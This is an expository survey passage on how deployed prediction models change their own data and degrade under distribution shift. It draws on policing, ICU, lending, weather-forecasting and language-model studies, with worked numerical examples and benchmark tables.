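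When the true rates differ, the long-run result is more extreme. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends to 100%, because each discovery in B makes another visit there more likely and discoveries are slightly more frequent there.

The proof gives only the eventual result, which can take a very long time to appear. If each area starts with ten records, and ignoring chance, B would reach 90% of patrols only after about 350 billion recorded incidents. If the officer found crime on 30% of visits to B, it would take only about 300 recorded incidents. The imbalance can also grow much faster when old records drop out, as in the policing software PredPol, because new records then count for more.

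Crimes that residents report don't depend on where officers patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. Suppose police give reported and discovered incidents equal weight, and both reflect true rates of 10% in A and 30% in B. A should get 25% of the patrols, but it gets about 18% under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive.

The bias can be corrected by giving less weight to incidents from districts that police patrol more. Suppose an officer spends 600 days in district A and 400 in district B, and finds an incident on 10% of days in each. The records show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 60/0.6 = 100 and 40/0.4 = 100, which correctly shows equal crime. "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" instead proposes discarding incidents at random, keeping each one from A with probability 0.4 and each one from B with probability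 0.6. This leaves 24 from each district on average.

Reweighting works only if the police know how likely each patrol was and sometimes visit both districts. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate everywhere. If they record twice as many incidents per crime in A, the reweighted data will still show twice as much crime there.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

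Police predictions don't change the number of crimes in the urn model, but in medicine a prediction can change whether the patient survives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative example. A hospital can treat patients with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because the treatment is costly and risky, the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival.

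A model gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses them ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the estimate falls to 0%. The prediction is self-fulfilling, and 0% is a stable point because new records will match it for as long as the hospital acts on it. The hospital would not find out if ECMO improved enough to save a third of these patients.

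A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. In another of their examples, a model predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and staff give those patients fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose 60 of 100 high-risk patients would develop it without treatment, but only 20 do with treatment. The model's estimate of 60% was right for untreated patients, but it looks wrong because it is three times the observed rate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will estimate 20%. Staff might then stop treating such patients, and the rate would return to 60%.

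Hospitals cannot reliably tell helpful models from harmful ones by their accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It keeps the treatment for those who a model predicts will live longest, the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

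For example, suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, only 30 of them survive that long. The model already predicted lower survival for this group, so it now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

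The opposite can happen when a model helps. Suppose that without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a preventive drug, and only 15 of those patients have a heart attack. The two groups' heart attack rates are now so similar that the model's risk groups barely predict who will have one.

| Use of the model | Bad outcomes among 200 patients, before and after | AUC before and after |
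|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withdrawn from patients with fast-growing tumours | 80, then 100 deaths | 0.60, then 0.70 |
| Preventive drug given to high-risk patients | 50, then 25 heart attacks | 0.70, then 0.56 |

A rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on what the hospital did before. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, when a hospital switches to treating only patients with a good outlook, a rise means harm if it used to treat everyone and benefit if it used to treat nobody. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, so the rule may not apply to more complicated cases.

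Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative but still not enough. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital has either not changed any treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become miscalibrated. In the cancer example, the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and 30% did. In the heart example, the predicted heart attack rate was 40% and the actual rate was 15%. The direction of the error suggests harm in the first case and benefit in the second, but a sicker or healthier group of patients would produce the same figures.

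### What the decision alters

In a review of 24 papers, Pagan and colleagues found five kinds of feedback loop.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears in the data | Non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score |
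| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the people it hired |

An organisation needs to know which of these problems it has, because a fix for one may not work for another. Reweighting can correct for uneven patrols, where the police choose which crimes they see, but not for the ECMO records. If every patient in a group was refused the machine, reweighting their deaths can't show how many it would have saved.

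People may also change their data on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that learns a model uses the number of books at home to help predict students' success. The family buys more books. If nobody reads them, the number of books rises without any change in the child, and it becomes a worse predictor of success. If the child does read them, the higher success the model now predicts may come true.

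A model can cause more than one kind of distribution shift. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. A triage model may cause covariate shift by changing which patients arrive, and a model that prompts staff to prevent readmissions causes concept shift.

### When the outside world changes too

The basic theory assumes that the model is the only thing that changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption and treat the data at time t as a mixture:

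Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

Here D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is Pₜ's share, between 0 and 1.

A large outside part can make retraining more stable. Take the lender whose surcharge has the stronger effect, with a coefficient of 1.5. Its estimates would normally diverge. But suppose half its borrowers have old contracts that its estimates cannot affect, and 4% of them default. The overall rate is then

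0.5 × (2 + 1.5 × estimate) + 0.5 × 4 = 3 + 0.75 × estimate

Retraining now converges to a predicted default rate of 12%. That rate is correct for all borrowers together but inaccurate for either group, since 20% of those who pay the surcharge default and 4% of the others do. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is harmless.

When the outside part keeps changing, the stable point moves too, and the lender has to keep following it. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper limit on the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using the current stable point at each step. The limit rises with the distance the stable point moves and with the strength of the feedback. Suppose the coefficient is again 0.5 and a worsening economy adds 0.2 percentage points to the default rate between each retraining and the next. Without feedback, the lender's estimate would always be 0.2 points too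 low. With feedback, the shortfall approaches 0.4 points, because each increase in the estimate raises the default rate further.

### Finding out how the data respond

An organisation can use most of this theory only if it knows how its model changes its data, which it rarely does. It can check whether a model is stable by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it requires comparing the model with every other possible model, each on the data it would have produced.

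At its stable point, the lender estimates a default rate of 4%, and 4% of borrowers default. This result fits the rule 2 + 0.5 × estimate, but it also fits a constant default rate of 4% with no feedback. The lender cannot distinguish between the two by making more loans at the same estimate.

The lender can estimate the coefficient from past versions of its model if it has kept a record of them. It estimated a default rate of 2% and saw 3%, then estimated 3% and saw 3.5%. That gives a coefficient of 0.5, provided nothing else changed in between. A recession that added half a point would have produced the same figures without any feedback. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) builds on a method that uses the history of past models in this way, and warns that an organisation that ignores how its model affects the data can update the model in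 a direction that makes matters worse.

Randomisation removes the doubt about the recession. Suppose the lender sets its estimate at 3% for a random half of its new borrowers and at 5% for the rest. A recession would affect both groups about equally. If the rule holds, 3.5% of the first group and 4.5% of the second will default. Raising the estimate by two points therefore raises the default rate by one point, so the coefficient is again 0.5. The lender would need about 6,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also be charging some borrowers more just for the experiment, and the extra charge would push some of them into default.

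The experiment is useless without good logs. For each borrower, the lender has to record the estimate it used, the probability with which it chose that estimate, the interest rate it charged and how the loan turned out. It can't recover the estimates later by running its current model on old files, because the model has changed. Google made this kind of mistake in public when it replaced its past flu estimates with a newer model's.

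Lee and Zrnic also study algorithms that continually deploy slightly altered models and observe how the loss changes. Their guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and strong feedback can make it non-convex. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a serious obstacle for a model with thousands of parameters, though not for a lender with a single estimate.

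All these experiments assume that the same model always produces the same response from people, as does the basic theory, in which the distribution map depends only on the current model. Lucas's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because people also react to what they expect to happen next. Borrowers who have seen a lender raise its rates twice may respond differently the third time, so a coefficient measured last year may no longer hold.

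For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not. The trial compares how their patients fare, so it measures benefit directly, without relying on the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model out of date.

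They suggest building models that estimate how a patient would do under a particular treatment. For the transplant patients, such a model would estimate the chance of survival with and without ECMO. A hospital could then see that a patient with a poor outlook might still benefit greatly from ECMO. To train such a model, researchers need either data from a randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and a hospital that has refused ECMO to every transplant patient has neither.

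## Controlled tests of models on later or altered data

Anyone with dated records can quickly test a model on a later period, whereas a randomised trial in a hospital can take years. The researcher fits a model to early records, leaves it unchanged and scores it on later ones. The model's predictions can't have affected those records, so a lower score means either that the data have shifted or that the later cases are harder to predict.

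Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) discuss how to separate these two explanations in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for such tests. In one of them, a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then has to find them in North American fields. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow close together. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on them would make more mistakes than a European model makes at home. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained on the new cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, express it as a ratio:

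relative regret = (old model's error on new cases ÷ lowest achievable error on new cases) − 1

Suppose a model gets 10% of old cases and 30% of new cases wrong, and the best model of the same type for the new cases gets 24% of them wrong. The relative regret is 30/24 − 1, or 25%. The error rate rose by 20 percentage points, but only six come from using an old model.

Researchers rarely have enough new cases to train a model on those alone. Koh and colleagues swapped some of the old training cases for new ones where they could. Otherwise, they usually compared the model's score on new cases with its score on held-out cases from the old source.

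### Large losses, and some datasets with none

The first four rows of the table come from Koh and colleagues. The other five come from *Wild-Time*, in which Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on data from an earlier period and tested them on later data.

| Task | Change | Comparison | Comparison score | Score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Old hospitals | 93.2% | 70.3% |
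| Find wheat heads | New continent | Some new training data | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use, worst region | Later years | Some new training data | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete computer code | New projects | Old projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Tell gender from yearbook portraits | After 1970 | Old period | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Classify land use, all regions | 2016–17 | Old period | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Predict return to hospital within 15 days | After 2013 | Old period | 73.0% | 61.3% |
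| Predict death in hospital (AUC) | After 2013 | Old period | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Assign a topic to a news headline | After 2015 | Old period | 79.4% | 70.4% |

The two land-use rows draw on the same collection of satellite images. Across all regions, the model scored four points lower on average on images from the later years. That average hides a larger gap in the region where it did worst, where a model trained on some later images scored 16 points higher.

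Yao and colleagues write in their abstract that scores fell by 20% on average, but their table of six tasks gives an average loss of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The losses don't grow steadily with time. The portrait model, trained on pictures from before 1970, was more accurate on pictures from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86. Perhaps some fashions of the early 1980s were further from the training pictures.

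Some shifts barely reduced performance. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of their collection for this reason. The tasks included judging whether Amazon and Yelp reviews from later years were favourable, and recognising objects from a car in new places. Liu and colleagues found little relative regret when they trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular datasets and tested them on the smallest.

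### How often the relation itself changed

Lenders and hospitals mostly keep their records in tables, but researchers have tested models less on tables than on images and text. Many older tabular datasets can't be used to test models over time. *TabReD* (2024) counts 53 existing tabular datasets that may have drifted during collection, and only 15 of them include the dates needed to check. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own distribution shift.

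Liu and colleagues went further and asked why performance fell. They used American census data, traffic accidents and taxi journeys, mostly comparing one state or city with another. To separate covariate shift from concept shift, they compared the old and new places on the kinds of case that both contain, giving each kind of case x the weight

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Each group gets a weight of pq/(p + q), where p is its share of the old cases and q is its share of the new ones. A group that makes up 10% of the old cases and 40% of the new ones gets a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, and a group missing from either set gets zero. After this weighting, both sets have the same mix of inputs, so any remaining difference in the model's accuracy comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

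Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of places or periods. In 87.2% of these pairs, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for over half the loss, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. A model that predicted long taxi rides in New York was 16.1 points less accurate in Bogotá, entirely because of this change. A model that predicted who earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, and the change accounted for 89% of that loss.

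The exception is the paper's test over time. A model predicting who had public health insurance, trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2017, lost 6.4 points, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of that loss. The paper's headline result is therefore mainly about geography, and is not evidence that time usually changes the relation too.

The Puerto Rico case also shows that concept shift can depend on which facts the records contain. Liu and colleagues suspected that English matters for earnings in California in a way it does not in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, so much of the apparent difference between the two labour markets came from a missing variable. Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement when they moved the model from California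 to South Dakota.

### Special training methods and newer data

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to ordinary training (minimising the average loss) that should perform better after a shift. Koh and colleagues tried three: IRM, which looks for invariant features; CORAL, which makes a model's internal summaries of the inputs more statistically alike across sources; and Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss.

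For three of the datasets, the results allow a direct comparison with simply adding new data.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best of the three methods | Ordinary training with some new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify land use, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 48.6% |
| Identify a genetic change from cell images | 29.9% | 28.4% | 39.8% |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

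None of the special methods beat ordinary training on these tasks, but adding some new cases to the training data raised the score a great deal. The comparison is a little unfair, since somebody has to label the new cases, and an organisation facing a sudden change won't have any yet. But it suggests that organisations should spend their money on collecting and labelling new cases rather than on special methods.

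The clear success came with a model that flags abusive online comments. It classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst. Group DRO raised that worst-group figure to 70.0%. The method could help because the training data already contained the neglected groups.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ordinary training, on their later periods. A different method was best for almost every task. Even knowing the best method for each task in advance would have gained only 3.4 points on average, less than a third of the loss. Several methods trained on the data in date order, which favours the most recent cases. In its simplest form, this raised accuracy from 45.9% to 50.3% in predicting a research paper's field from its title, but lowered it from 54.1% to 44.3% in classifying land use. This mixed result is roughly what the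 theory of training windows predicts.

The result for tabular data has held up in a larger test. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the tabular study, compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of basic model type and its settings mattered more than the robust method's assumptions about how far the data might shift.

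A small amount of new data can also help more if it comes from the people for whom the relation has changed most. In the income example, Liu and colleagues found that these were mainly graduates in fields such as business, law and education. Adding 250 records from this group improved the model more than adding 250 random records from the new place.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

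When a model fails on later data, many things have usually changed at once. Removing one kind of event from the training data gives a cleaner test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

They used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later, then repeats the step to look several days ahead. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and nobody programs the laws of physics into it. The researchers prepared five versions of the data for 1979–2015:

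- the full record
- a record without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a record of the same reduced size that keeps the strong cyclones and drops other moments at random
- a record without the strong cyclones of the western Pacific
- a record without those of the North Atlantic.

The third version is the control. Removing the strong cyclones removed a quarter of the data, so without a control the team couldn't tell whether a bad forecast came from the missing cyclones or from having less training data. The team trained five networks on each version from different random starting points, 25 in all, each taking about a week on four high-end processors.

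The researchers tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so the researchers counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm.

The results for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, were typical. Networks trained on the full or randomly reduced record forecast the strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. Networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly. The pressure in their forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days.

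The same happened across the 20 storms. When the researchers started these networks from a cyclone that was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, the forecasts moved back towards the strengths found in that data. Underestimating a storm is especially dangerous because people who relied on the forecast would have stayed at home. The usual checks would not have caught the error, because all the networks predicted ordinary global weather about equally well, and those trained without strong cyclones also did comparably well on the storms' paths and on weaker cyclones.

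Those networks' training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. This didn't help, probably because such storms get their energy differently and their low pressure goes with strong winds much less consistently. Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. Networks trained without the strong cyclones of the western Pacific forecast that every tested storm there would strengthen, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. They did about as well as networks trained on all the data for three of the 13 Pacific storms, but worse on the rest, perhaps because about half of all the strong cyclones in the record come from that ocean. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the researchers reached the same conclusion about the 2024 rainfall over Dubai, which was unprecedented there but not elsewhere.

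So this model could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms from another, but not after training only on weak ones. Its forecasts broke a basic balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre. That does not seem to explain the failure, since the networks trained on the full record broke the balance about as badly and still forecast the strong storms.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the team tested only one fairly early model on one kind of event. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports better results for three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading conventional forecast by more near cyclones than they did worldwide. However, these were finished models, and their training data presumably included many violent storms.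 The results are encouraging for the next ordinary hurricane season, but they don't show how the models would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

### Language models and facts that have changed

A language model learns from text written before a cutoff date, but people keep asking it questions after that date. The right answer to the same question, such as "Who runs PayPal?", can change over time, which is a form of concept shift. The cutoff is also hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because their makers used newer text in later stages of training.

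Models can also struggle with facts that changed shortly before their training cutoff. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, questioned 67 models about the reform, and at least 20 could describe it correctly. Yet when asked which province an old address is in, without a date in the question, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date raised this to as much as 100% for some models.

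The likely reason is that decades of text place these addresses in the old provinces and only a little places them in the new ones, so a question without a date gets the more common answer. The invented lender's model reproduced a 12% default rate for the same reason.

Phan and Nguyen also tried giving the date elsewhere, but only on 80 addresses and with one run per model. Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's question. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

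Models show a similar weakness on recent medical knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on about 16,500 questions and found that their average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Newer questions may simply be harder, which is the problem Koh and colleagues raised about wheat fields.

Users can't rely on a model to sound unsure when its facts are outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examined six small models on questions such as who heads a government or coaches a team. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency barely distinguished facts that had changed since the training cutoff from those that had not, with an AUC of 0.49–0.56. A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity reached 0.80–0.93.

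This is surprising, because a model can't have learned of a change that happened after its training. The signal may reflect how likely a fact is to change, or how long the office-holder had already served. In a simulation where someone could check only a fifth of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a rule based on how often each kind of fact changes. The classifier is therefore useful, but not far better than the simple rule.

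#### Search, size and updating

Searching the web removes most outdated answers. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of openly available models. Without search, Luna got 23% of the open questions right. With its own web search, it was right in 93.5% of the replies that gave an answer.

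Some of the remaining errors are hard to excuse. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. That August, the researchers told Luna the date and asked whether Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

Across all the models, when given the same search results, 6.4% of replies based only on the short extracts in the results list were outdated, compared with 1.3% when a model opened a page and cited it. The difference may arise because the questions on which models skip the reading are of a different kind, so Walters and colleagues also gave three models the right page. For 50 claims about which club a player belongs to, outdated answers fell from 14 to none for one model and from 11 to one for another. For the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, they only halved, from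 16 to eight.

The researchers then measured how strongly each layer of Qwen3-8B favoured the old and the new club. When the model failed, some earlier layers favoured the new club, but the last layers favoured the old one. The page had some effect, but not enough to replace the old answer.

Larger models are not reliably safer. Given the same search results, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% on open questions and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 92.4%, a difference of only a few questions. Qwen3-8B scored lowest, at 85.8%, so very small models may well do worse. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors.

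The other remedy is to continue training on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of one to eight billion parameters, then tested them on true-or-false questions drawn from later news. Accuracy rose for five of the six, by as much as 12.2 points for OLMo2-7B, and fell by 1.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B. Size didn't predict the gain, and Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, improved by only 1.9 points. The models' general abilities barely changed.

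The net gain includes changes in both directions. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the later questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes are probably guesses, since true-or-false questions are easy to get right by luck. An organisation that updates a model should still recheck answers that used to be right as well as those that were wrong. Updating with six billion tokens (pieces of words) of carefully selected text worked about as well as using 40 billion from a broader selection.

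### What benchmarks cannot show

Researchers often choose the shifts in these tests because a model fails on them. Koh and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both required a substantial drop in performance before including a dataset, so the average loss in either collection isn't a reliable guide to what a typical organisation should expect. For the same reason, the datasets with no loss show that harmless shifts exist but not how common they are. Yao and colleagues also kept only gradual changes, which excludes sudden ones such as the 2009 influenza pandemic.

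A test on later records also misses any error that those records share with the training data, just as the lender's held-out test did.

Benchmarks also leave out how people react to a model's predictions. A hospital using the readmission model would see which patients it flagged, and might keep them in longer or phone them at home. The doctors in the test data could not respond to its predictions, because they treated their patients years before the model was trained. Its 61.3% accuracy on later patients therefore estimates how it would perform in a hospital that ignored its predictions.

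## Simulations and experiments on feedback loops

A simulation can include how people react to a model's predictions, which a test on old records leaves out. The researcher lets the predictions change some of the records, retrains the model on the updated records, and repeats the process. But the researcher has to choose how strongly people react, and that choice can determine the outcome. An experiment on real people can measure the reaction, but researchers seldom retrain a model on the results.

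### Police patrols in Oakland and Los Angeles

The urn model showed that a loop could send ever more patrols to one district. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for a similar effect with real records and a commercial algorithm. The records were of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and the algorithm came from PredPol, a large seller of predictive policing software. It divides a city into grid squares and forecasts crime in each square for the next day. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in one square at time t:

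λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum covers crimes recorded there at past times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the expected rate by θω, and this increase decays at rate ω. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a crime adds 0.03 expected crimes per day at first, about half that after a week, and 0.3 in total. The formula has no term for how much time police spent in the square.

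Lum and Isaac first ran the algorithm on the unaltered records, noting which squares it flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Most of these squares already had many recorded drug crimes. Police who followed the forecasts would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates based on a health survey put drug use at roughly the same level in both groups. This part of the study had no feedback loop, and the algorithm only repeated a pattern that was already in the records.

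To create a loop, the researchers assumed that officers find more crime wherever they patrol. Each day the simulation added 20% to the crimes observed in the squares the algorithm flagged, and the algorithm used the larger numbers in later forecasts. The gap between its forecasts for flagged and other squares grew wider than it had with the original records.

The 20% increase is an assumption, and it also seems to limit how much the feedback loop can raise a forecast. If the simulation added 20% to the original count each time, a square that the algorithm flagged every day would end up with 1.2 times its original records. Its forecast would rise by roughly a fifth and then stop rising, whereas the urn model has no such limit.

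Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, and doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer a separate estimate of it. She added that the loop doesn't depend on the survey. Even if the records were representative at the start, the extra crimes officers found in flagged squares would make them unrepresentative. That follows, as long as officers do find extra crimes there. But the news organisation The Markup (2021) points out that the study involved no actual predictions by the company, so it can't show what any police force did with them.

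The Los Angeles trial tested the algorithm with real officers. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the other days, but the officers didn't know which. The comparison covers 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days. Two of the three researchers who analysed the arrests, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol.

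Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithm days and other days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or within the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were also about the same, except in one division, where they were slightly lower on algorithm days. But inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, and the number of arrests per crime supports that explanation.

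| Division | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the Foothill difference is statistically significant.

These results don't refute the Oakland simulation, because the trial compared the algorithm with an analyst who may have relied on equally skewed records. If both sent officers to the same kinds of neighbourhood, the racial make-up of arrests would match even if both were biased. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place.

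The Los Angeles algorithm also forecast different crimes. These were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby, whereas police find many drug crimes only by looking for them. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be justified if a police force trains the algorithm on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

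The design also made a feedback loop hard to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same division, so any distortion of the crime records on algorithm days could have influenced the analyst's later maps. And because officers patrolled both sets of boxes, the trial can't show how much extra crime officers find in a place by patrolling it, which is the effect the 20% represents. A direct test would have to assign whole districts to the algorithm for many months, retrain it on drug arrests, and compare the results with an independent measure of drug crime.

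### Retraining on patients the model has affected

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. They used 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, with 47 facts about each. About 10% of the patients died. The first model learned from records dated 1996–97, and for each later year up to 2019 the simulation repeated these steps:

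1. The model predicts which patients will die.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, and the doctor trusts it, the simulation changes the record to a death. This represents a doctor who gives comfort care instead of treatment.
3. The researchers retrain the model on the altered records. They then reset its cut-off so that it flags 20% of the patients whom the records show as survivors.

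A small example shows how the third step makes things worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and doctors always trust the model and withhold treatment from the patients it flags. It wrongly flags 180 of the 900, or 20%, and the records now show those 180 as deaths. In the next group of 1,000, the model ranks patients by risk in the same way. The last group's records contain only 720 survivors, so to flag 20% of recorded survivors, the cut-off has to drop far enough to include another 144 people. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients who could survive, or 36%, though the rate calculated from the records is still 20%. After another round, it flags 49%.

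The rise in the study was slower than this because the researchers also used the original, unaltered records to set the cut-off. But in a test with about 50 updates, false alarms kept rising. The AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

The loop also reversed the usual advice about updating. A model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when predictions had no effect on the records, but worse when they did. After a change of computer system, an earlier study of the hospital's data had recommended training only on the latest year, but with the loop this was one of the worst choices. Recent data help when the outside world changes, but in this case they contained more of the model's own errors.

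Adam and colleagues then made doctors ignore some of the model's false alarms, which slowed the rise considerably. They also tried removing suspect records before retraining. Discarding every new patient the model had flagged worked best, and removed almost exactly the false entries. Discarding surplus deaths at random did nearly as well, and better than discarding the flagged patients with the least certain predictions. Discarding flagged patients also raised the AUC when there was no loop, so some of its benefit in these data is probably unrelated to feedback.

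They rightly call their study a worst-case analysis, since with full trust in the model, every false alarm kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. By contrast, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a model that mostly helps. They used records from 130,000 patients in New York and Boston hospital systems and divided the records for each task into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, then retrained it and repeated the process.

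In each period, a fixed share of the patients who the model correctly predicted would die without treatment received effective treatment and survived. As in the sepsis example, a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk of death.

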